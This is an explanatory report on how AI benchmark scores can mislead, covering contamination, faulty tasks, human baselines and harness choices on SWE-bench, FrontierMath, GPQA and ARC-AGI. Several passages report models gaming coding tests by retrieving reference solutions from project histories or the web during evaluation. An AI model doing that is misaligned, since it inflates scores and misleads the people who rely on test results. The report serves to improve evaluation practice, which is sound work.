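OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the experiment. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model the full details of each task, including the reference solution, and had it question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit task details from the model, and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated each reply from no contamination to strong contamination. For the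 strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini gave the new code and the line numbers where it belonged. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong contamination, so the experiment shows that some of the tasks were in the models' training data but not how many.

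It also doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores, though OpenAI has one clue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that the setting was added around version 4.1 of the software. If memory explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's score on the 500-task benchmark by about six percentage points.

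A system with internet access can also find a solution during the test, even if it never saw one in training. The coding company Cursor examined how models solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to a summary by Hyrax (2026), 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from the project's stored history or the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

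The fall is smaller than the 63% suggests. The retrieved solutions accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without help. A system may look up an answer it doesn't need, so testers have to remove the access and run the test again to find out whether it did.

### Who wrote, paid for and can see the tasks

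Readers of a result on private tasks need to know who has had access to the tasks, and they can easily get the wrong impression, as FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see all of the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withholds.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI had funded it. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Epoch AI had told contributors to keep their problems confidential and not to email about them. The public learned of the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3 and the model's FrontierMath score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that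 Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Several readers found this unconvincing. A contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept such a promise, even a written one. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many versions of a model and continuing with whichever scores best. Suppose that 20 versions each have a 25% chance of solving any of 300 problems. Luck will typically move each score about 2.5 points up or down. The best of the 20 will score about 30% on average, but its expected score on new problems will still be 25%.

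Epoch AI could check for a larger effect because it had withheld some problems from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's o3 figure but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on withheld problems. Epoch AI later compared a newer model's results on shared and withheld problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not.

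If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, one would expect the opposite pattern. The result is good evidence against a large unfair advantage, at least for that model, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since the 20 withheld problems may have been easier. Testers who plan this comparison should choose the withheld tasks at random, as Epoch AI did with the 50 withheld solutions.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, goes further than withholding some answers and proposes that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. This would be the safest arrangement for a claim of human-level performance, though the audit would need funding. Even with an auditor, a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the text of each task during the test. The questions are therefore fully secret only until their first use, though testers can keep the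 solutions secret for years.

### Faulty tasks and false ceilings

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can look for them. A faulty task typically rejects correct answers, either because the answer key is wrong or because the software tests require something the description doesn't mention. If 30% of tasks are faulty in this way, a system that solves 90% of the sound ones scores only 63%, and a perfect system scores 70%. Scores then level off because of the faulty tasks, though it looks as if the technology has reached a limit.

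Three audits in 2026 found that such errors were common in leading benchmarks. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified in February, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro in July. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to all of FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Share found faulty | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 | At least six software engineers per task, with a second team re-checking the faults they reported |
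| SWE-bench Pro | 731 by an automatic filter, which flagged 286 for closer review | 27.4% of the 731 in one review, 34.1% in the other | AI agents and a researcher in the first review, five engineers per task in the second |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | AI-assisted review, followed by human review |

The 59.4% applies only to 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks collect among such failures, and they make up a larger share of the failures as systems improve. For example, if ten tasks in a test of 100 are impossible to pass, a weak system that solves 27 of the 90 sound tasks has 73 failures, of which ten (14%) are caused by the faulty tasks. A strong system that solves 81 of the sound tasks has 19 failures, and the same ten tasks account for 53% of them.

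If all the tasks OpenAI did not check are sound, its finding means that 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4%, are faulty. A system that solves tasks legitimately should therefore stall at about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

Most of the faults were in the software tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in one particular way. The tests for one task required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description does not mention, so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Three experts had reviewed every task in 2024 to remove such problems.

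OpenAI responded in February by recommending SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score above about 70% should make a tester suspicious. Part of the explanation is that some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. Models can also guess, remember or look up an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

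Errors in FrontierMath misled its makers. At the launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of the benchmark current models could solve, cautiously assuming an error rate of 10%. It pooled every run of every model on the three easier tiers and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that the total would stay below 70% even with many more attempts.

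Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had been free of known errors. The match between the two figures is partly a coincidence, since a model may still have gotten credit on some of the flawed problems. But many of the problems that seemed beyond the reach of AI probably had wrong answer keys.

GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% before the correction to 72.5% after it, according to figures that the consultancy Digital Applied compiled from other sources in *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The first score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI removed seven problems, leaving 41, and corrected twelve. If GPT-5.5 had originally answered those twelve correctly but received no credit for them, its corrected score would be 29 out of 41, or 71%. The errors alone could therefore explain nearly the whole rise.

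A tester can reduce such errors by having several people solve each task without seeing the answer key. Strong AI systems can also help, because a task is worth rechecking when they agree on an answer that differs from the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags looked valid, though the human review was not yet complete.

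Testers should audit the tasks that the system passed, or at least a random sample of them, as well as those it failed. If they re-examine only the failures, corrections can only raise the system's score, and tests that wrongly accepted its answers will go unnoticed. They should then regrade the people's answers with the same corrected key. Outsiders can do some of this work if the tasks are public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a commenter who had audited the entire benchmark alone and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

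### Keeping only the questions that models fail

How a test's makers choose the questions can make it unfair, even if every task is new and the answer key is correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of difficult questions from specialists in many fields, used adversarial filtering. The organisers tried each proposed question on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. This is a sensible way to build a test that is hard for current models, but it makes a comparison with people unfair to the models.

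In an invented example, a tester collects 100 questions, half about long calculations and half about shapes in space. The model is better at calculation and the people are better at shapes, but each side solves 60 questions overall. The tester then discards every question the model solved.

| Questions | Number | Model solves | People solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Shapes | 50 | 20 | 40 |
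| **All candidates** | **100** | **60** | **60** |
| **Kept after filtering** | **40** | **0** | **28** |

People now score 70% (28 of the 40 remaining questions) and the model scores zero, although they did equally well on the original questions. The 70% figure is correct if, within each type, people do as well on the questions the model failed as on the rest. Part of the gap arises because the tester removed the questions the model answered correctly, regardless of how people did on them. The rest arises because 30 of the 40 remaining questions are about shapes, where people are stronger.

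A newer model will not score zero, because the tester did not select the questions against it. It will still be at a disadvantage if it shares the older model's weaknesses, as models from different developers often seem to. In Epoch AI's pooled runs, most of the FrontierMath problems that one group of runs solved were also solved by another group.

Filtering also concentrates errors. If five of the 100 answer keys are wrong, the model is marked wrong on all five, and they stay in the test. If it solves 57 of the other 95, the tester keeps 43 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to nearly 12%. Later models will also be marked wrong when they answer those five correctly.

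It is just as unfair to drop every question that the people in a trial run failed and then compare the system with those same people, because this gives them a perfect score. For a claim of human-level performance, it is better to select tasks for how well they represent the field, before either side has tried them. If the test is too easy for both, the tester can write a harder one and give it to both sides.

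## Measuring human performance on the same tasks

An AI system can look superhuman because the people in the comparison were rushed, badly paid or new to the format. Testers therefore have to plan the human baseline as carefully as the tasks, and publish enough detail for readers to judge whether the comparison favours the AI or the humans.

### Early warnings from language tests

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examined language-understanding benchmarks on which systems had outscored people. One of them, SuperGLUE, has ten tasks, and the best systems beat the human baseline on six. But on almost every task, the systems had answered the full test set and the people only a sample of it. On one task, BoolQ, the sample was 100 questions, about 3% of the set. A small sample may by chance be easier or harder than the rest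 of the set, which could favour either side.

Other choices clearly put the people at a disadvantage. Those who did ReCoRD, a reading task, earned $3.60 an hour, while workers on six of the other tasks earned $23.75. The best system outscored them by 96.4 to 91.7, and Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the gap. Errors in the answer keys also lowered people's scores more than systems' scores. For one question about motion, the key accepted "Mass of the object" and rejected "The object's mass". A system trained on similar questions can pick up the key writer's quirks, which a careful reader has no way to guess. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and no evidence that they weren't, because nobody had run the comparison properly.

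The problem persisted after those benchmarks. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines for general-purpose AI models. Drawing on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation, they built a framework for designing, running and reporting baselines, and condensed their recommendations into a checklist. They used the checklist to review the 115 studies, and other researchers can use it to plan new ones. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Romero and colleagues, whose 2026 paper has Wei as a co-author, list the main faults found in that review as small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Different test sets had been a central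 complaint of Tedeschi and colleagues two years before the review.

### Choosing the people

The way participants are recruited can raise or lower the human score. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, which requires measuring how long people take. Its participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and got 495 of 733 attempts right. Acquaintances of AI researchers are probably better than most people at technical problems, which raises the baseline and makes a system look worse. Anonymous online workers who want to finish quickly have the opposite effect. The 31 participation records in *Think Fast* also came from two sources with no common way of identifying people, so they may belong to fewer than 31 people.

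If the reference group is working mathematicians, testers need evidence that the participants belong to it, such as a degree, publications or a qualifying test. A lax check lowers the baseline by letting in weaker people, while a strict one can raise it too far. For six of its tasks, SuperGLUE admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in a training round. This kept out careless people but also honest people of below-average skill, so the result no longer described the typical worker. Testers should also use separate questions for any qualifying round. If they choose people by their results on the real test, some will be chosen because they were lucky, and their luck will inflate the baseline.

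A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on the average, but it doesn't correct a bias in recruitment. *PICon* (2026) tests whether AI systems that play invented characters stay consistent under questioning. It recruited its human baseline by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in further participants. The sample grew from 20 to 63 people in five waves, and recruitment stopped because no wave had changed the averages significantly. This check is weaker than it sounds because each comparison was between the enlarged group and the group before it, and 53 of the final 63 people were in both. The sample also leaned towards Koreans, and recruiting more people in the same way might not have changed that.

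### Pay, time and tools

Pay has to be high enough for people to try hard, but the payment rule also affects their results. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 407 people on visual puzzles for the second version of ARC-AGI. Participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The bonus rewarded effort, but because the session had a fixed length, participants could earn more by abandoning hard puzzles to look for easier ones. The researchers counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so each abandoned puzzle could lower the human success rate. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks and enough time to finish them would remove most of this incentive.

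A short time limit usually favours the AI model. The model may finish in ten minutes what a mathematician would think about for a week, so a one-hour limit would cut off the mathematician without affecting the model's score. No single limit is fair for every purpose. Testers can allow the time people would normally have at work, or record scores at several limits so that readers can see whether people keep improving with more time.

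Taking away tools that people use every day also lowers their scores. A programmer who can't open the documentation will make mistakes that have little to do with skill. The AI system may have been trained on the same documentation, so banning internet access for both can put people at a disadvantage. People should therefore be allowed to look things up, except for the test's solutions.

AI tools are a different matter, because a participant who uses them turns the human baseline into a mixture. Suppose that people solve 40% of the tasks unaided, and that one in five secretly passes the work to a model that solves 70%. The measured baseline becomes

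0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%

If people in the human baseline use a chatbot, the system under test is compared with a group that includes another AI, or even a copy of itself. Pasting a held-out task into a chatbot also sends it to an AI company. Supervised sessions are the best protection, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, tests people in person. But many programmers now work with AI assistants all day, so a ban puts them in unfamiliar conditions and may lower their score. If the claim is about "programmers with their usual tools", testers can allow the assistants, but the comparison is then with people who have AI help.

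Finally, people and AI systems need the same tasks and instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and models received the same opening prompt and list of actions for the test's interactive puzzles. Neither was told the goal of a puzzle or that it came from an ARC test, and people had only one try at each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, people and systems both got two attempts. If only the systems had received a second attempt, the extra guesses would have raised their scores.

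Readers can check these choices only if testers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any difference between the human test and the AI's. Tedeschi and colleagues also want testers to publish each participant's answers, so that outsiders can recalculate the human score by another method. ARC Prize did something similar for ARC-AGI-3 by releasing 342 step-by-step recordings of human play.

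### Forty mathematicians and 23 problems

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT. About forty people, either specialists or undergraduates with outstanding competition records, formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team. The competition compared them with OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on the benchmark.

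The model solved five of the 23 problems (22%). Each team solved between three and six, with an average of about 4.4 (19%). Between them, the teams solved eight (35%), including all five that the model solved. The model beat the average team by about half a problem, which Epoch AI sensibly treats as roughly a tie.

Some features of the design helped the human teams. A team of five can divide the work and check one another's ideas, so it scores higher than most of its members would alone. Epoch AI also chose problems to suit the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. Seven problems were general enough for a good undergraduate, and the other 16 came from four areas in which some participants were experts. The teams would probably have done worse on a random selection of problems from the benchmark.

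Other features held the teams back. No team had an expert in all four areas. The model needed 5–20 minutes per problem, whereas participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, so more time might have helped the teams considerably. The scoring also gave teams a reason not to maximise correct answers. An advanced problem was worth two points and a general one was worth one, with a bonus point for each area in which a team solved anything. A team playing to win might therefore attempt a hard problem in a new area instead of an easier one it could have solved. Pay was also modest, as participants outside the winning teams received $150, or about $33 an hour.

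Epoch AI then tried to estimate how people would score on the whole benchmark, adjusting for difficulty because 70% of the competition problems were at the hardest level, compared with 40% of FrontierMath. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted a score of about 37% for o4-mini-medium, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. An adjustment that nearly doubles the model's known score can't be trusted for people, as Epoch AI largely acknowledges, though Epoch AI still suggests a human baseline of 30–50%. The comparison on the 23 problems is much more reliable, but it too depends on answer keys that predate the 2026 corrections.

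### Experts and outsiders on GPQA

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily reveal the answers. Its makers tested two groups of people, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on average and could use the web freely. Random guessing would give 25%.

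The outsiders' score makes the expert score more believable. If both groups had scored 60%, the questions might not have required much expertise, or the experts might not have been trying. The 31-point gap makes both possibilities unlikely.

Most AI developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both experts who checked it had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had not. This selection inflates the experts' score and lowers the outsiders', so a fair baseline for Diamond needs new participants. Romero and colleagues give the experts' average on Diamond as about 70%, and OpenAI used the same figure when it compared GPT-4's 39% with GPT-5.2's 92%.

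A model that scored 72% would have beaten two of these expert figures and fallen short of the third. A score of 92% is above all three, though the size of the lead still depends on which figure is used.

### The average person, the best person, or anyone

After the test, testers still have to turn many people's answers into one human level. In this invented example, five people attempt the same ten tasks.

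| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 70% |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| Chloe | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Dev | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 40% |
| Eva | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 30% |
| **People who solved it** | **5** | **4** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0** | |

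On the ten tasks, the average person scores 50% and the best person, Ana, scores 70%. The pooled score, which counts every task that was solved by at least one person, is 90%. A system that solves six tasks does better than the average person, slightly worse than Ana, and far worse than the pooled score.

Including Eva, the weakest participant, lowers the average from 55% to 50% but raises the pooled score from 80% to 90%, because she alone solved task 9. Adding people can never lower a pooled score, so testers can make the human level almost as high as they like by recruiting enough people. The best individual's score also tends to rise with the number of people, partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone who got lucky.

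A pooled human score should therefore be compared with a pooled machine score. If five people each had one attempt, the system should have five attempts too, and a task should count as solved if any attempt succeeds. This can change the result a great deal. Epoch AI cites evidence that the share of tasks a model solves at least once keeps rising as it makes more attempts. A pooled score also assumes that somebody can tell which answer is right. This is realistic for a proof that Lean can check, but much less so for a multiple-choice question on which five experts disagree. A majority vote doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. In the table it would give 60%, more than the average person's score, because the group outvotes individual mistakes. SuperGLUE's human baselines used a majority vote for most tasks and an average for one, so even within that collection human performance was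 not measured in a single way.

ARC-AGI-2 is the best-known case in which these numbers differed. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it, the results table listed 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for "at least 2 humans". According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle on average, and the organisers excluded any puzzle that fewer than two of them solved. The second score was therefore certain to be 100% before any AI took the test, and it didn't require any one person to solve every puzzle.

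The rule shows that a puzzle can be solved, and it removes many broken ones, but it is weaker evidence that a puzzle is easy for people. A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve still has about a 26% chance of being solved by two or more of ten testers and kept. A system that scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2 would be well above the average test-taker, but anyone who took 100% as the human level would conclude that it had failed to match people.

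Chollet and colleagues also reported that people succeeded in 62% of all attempts, including those on puzzles that the organisers later dropped. On the puzzles that were kept, people succeeded in 66% of attempts, and the average of the success rates for each puzzle was 75%. The 60% figure is the most useful for judging a system because it comes from the semi-private puzzles on which ARC Prize also scored the models.

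ARC-AGI-3 keeps the same minimum of two solvers, and ARC Prize again describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. In its 25 public environments, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. In one environment only two of 14 people succeeded, and in another all ten did. Scores also depend on how many actions a player takes to finish each level. ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best person on each level, but switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set the second-best result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this median only among people who completed the level, so on a hard level that most people failed, the "median player" is considerably better than a typical participant.

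The average or median individual score suits most claims that a system is human-level in a field. The pooled score is useful for a different claim, that the system can do everything in the test that at least one person can do. Testers should publish all of these scores and choose in advance which one they will use to judge the claim.

### When experts are too few or too expensive

Puzzles that take a few minutes are cheap to test on the general public. At the rates that Chollet and colleagues report, their 515 sessions and 8,277 correct answers would have cost at most about $120,000 in payments to participants. Research mathematics is another matter. The cost of expert time is

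problems × attempts per problem × hours per attempt × hourly pay

Take the invented test from earlier, with 200 problems and two working days for each. If five mathematicians attempt every problem at $100 an hour, the bill is

200 × 5 × 16 × $100 = $1,600,000

That is 16,000 hours of work, or about eight years for one person, not counting grading. In a small branch of mathematics, the testers might not find enough specialists, even if they had the money to pay them.

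The simplest way to save money is to give people a random subset of the problems. With 40 problems and three attempts at each, the cost falls to $192,000, and thirty mathematicians could do the work by attempting four problems each. The testers would then compare scores on those 40 problems only, even if the system had attempted all 200, and luck would play a larger part in the result. The subset has to be random because choosing problems that people can finish quickly would raise the human score.

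Shortening the time limit to half a day would also reduce the cost, to $240,000 for three attempts at each of the 200 problems. But the shorter limit would probably lower the human score, and the result would support a claim only about what mathematicians can do in half a day.

Testers can also start with people who are easier to find, such as doctoral students. If the system does clearly worse than the students, it is very unlikely to match professors, so testers don't need to pay professors to take the test. If it beats the students, testers still need to compare it with professors. Using competition results costs even less, since thousands of people have already taken the same exams. But those people chose to compete, and many trained for years on that kind of problem, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a mathematician who did neither would do.

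Some developers will have no human scores. The STREAM standard allows this if they explain why a human comparison was inappropriate or impractical and describe what they used instead, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgment. Romero and colleagues' method of extrapolating from other groups is another substitute, with the weaknesses already described. These substitutes may be reasonable for tracking progress or deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. But without measured human scores, a developer has no basis for calling a system human-level, even if it beats last year's model.

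## Running the system and grading its work

Once people have attempted the tasks, testers can run the system on them. They first have to decide what software surrounds the model, how large its budget is and how many attempts count. These decisions can change a score by tens of points.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

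ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and shortens long histories by summarising them, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

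| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

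Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the individual scores are less certain than their decimals suggest. Luck may partly explain why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning than with none. But it can't explain the gap between the harnesses, because every adapter score is far above every Standard score.

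Results from one system are also no evidence of what another can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example from the same month, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, so the announcement was not evidence that Astra could have.

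### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a system against people

For each level of a game that the system completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the median number taken by people who completed the level the first time they saw it. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in the benchmark's own paper would allow a score of 132% on a level, but *VISTA* (2026), which describes another harness for these games, gives the official scorer's version, which has a maximum of 115%.

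Later levels count for more, so level 5 has five times the weight of level 1. Suppose that people typically need ten actions for each level of a five-level game. A system completes levels 1 and 2 in ten actions each and levels 3 and 4 in twenty each, but never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 31.7%

The system has completed four of the five levels but gets less than a third of the marks. So Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of puzzles it solved or the share of people it outperformed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

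That would put even Astra's lower score above the average person's, but Astra played the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while the foundation's later testing policy describes the public ones as harder. Action counts give a more direct comparison. With the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

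Two rules affect this comparison. ARC Prize counts only actions that change the game, so a system can try out a thousand moves in its reasoning and only the one it makes counts. People's thinking isn't counted either, but they can't think through a thousand moves in a 90-minute session. The other rule works against the system: to save money, ARC Prize stops it on any level after five times the human median number of actions. The foundation expects this to make little difference, since finishing a level that slowly earns only 4% of the marks for it. But a system stopped on level 2 of a five-level game never reaches the last three levels, which carry 80% of the weight.

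### The case for each figure

ARC Prize's main argument for the Standard harness is that it allows a fair comparison between companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with it, and many news reports compared that figure with Astra's 99.9%. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage did the same. The figure comparable to Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, Astra's score with the Standard harness.

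A minimal harness also makes it harder for people to do part of the system's work. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The researchers who built it had apparently supplied a strategy that worked in some games but not others, so the 97.1% was partly their achievement.

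OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that the Standard harness didn't preserve its models' memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. With both memory features turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its adapter contains no advice about the puzzles, and any developer can use the same features.

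Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* supports testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. The paper acknowledges the drawback that a better harness then makes the model look more intelligent, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

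The adapter's figure is better for judging whether a system is human-level, because the people in ARC Prize's testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a system that can't is at a disadvantage they didn't have. The Standard figure is better for comparing different companies' models. Neither figure shows whether Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that it is.

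### Tools, web access and budgets

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools combined, since the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

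Whether to allow web access depends on what the test is meant to measure. A search engine would invalidate a test of memory for historical events, but mathematicians normally use one in their work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web because the problems are private and looking up papers is allowed. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. ARC Prize leaves web search off because searches could leak private tasks.

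Limits on how much a model may write can also lower its score. Epoch AI normally allowed models 100,000 tokens (the word fragments they read and write) for each FrontierMath problem. GPT-5 scored 25% under this limit and 29% under one ten times higher. It had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of problems, so the limit can account for at most three points of the four-point difference. Testers should publish how often a system ran out of tokens, time or money, as Epoch AI did here.

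People were much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid them $115 per session plus $5 for each completed game, and they attempted about nine games per session, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. At the 42% success rate from the public games, a completed game costs about $35, including the bonus. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. (ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that excludes what people are paid.) All twelve Astra runs also exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. If testers can exceed the limit for models that interest them, it doesn't ensure that results are comparable.

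A harder case is a system that makes thousands of attempts in parallel and then submits one. Suppose running it costs $16,000 per problem, while a mathematician working for two days at $100 an hour costs $1,600. If someone claims the system is worth using in place of people, it should face what the same money would buy, either a team of ten mathematicians or one with twenty days. If the claim is only that the system can do what a mathematician can, one expert is a fair opponent, as long as the testers publish the cost. In both cases the system has to choose its answer without help, because testers who pick the correct attempt out of thousands have done the hardest part for it.

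### Success once and success every time

Three measures describe repeated attempts. If a system has the same chance p of solving a task on every attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect another, then

- pass@1 = p, the chance of success in a single attempt
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed

For a system that succeeds nine times out of ten, four attempts give

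pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999

pass^4 = 0.9⁴ = 0.656

The same system looks almost perfect by pass@k and fails about a third of the time by pass^k. Pass@k is useful when a quick and reliable check can find the good attempt, as with a proof that Lean can verify. Pass^k suits work that nobody checks, such as a payroll program that has to be right every month. Pass@1 is the fair measure for comparison with people who had one try.

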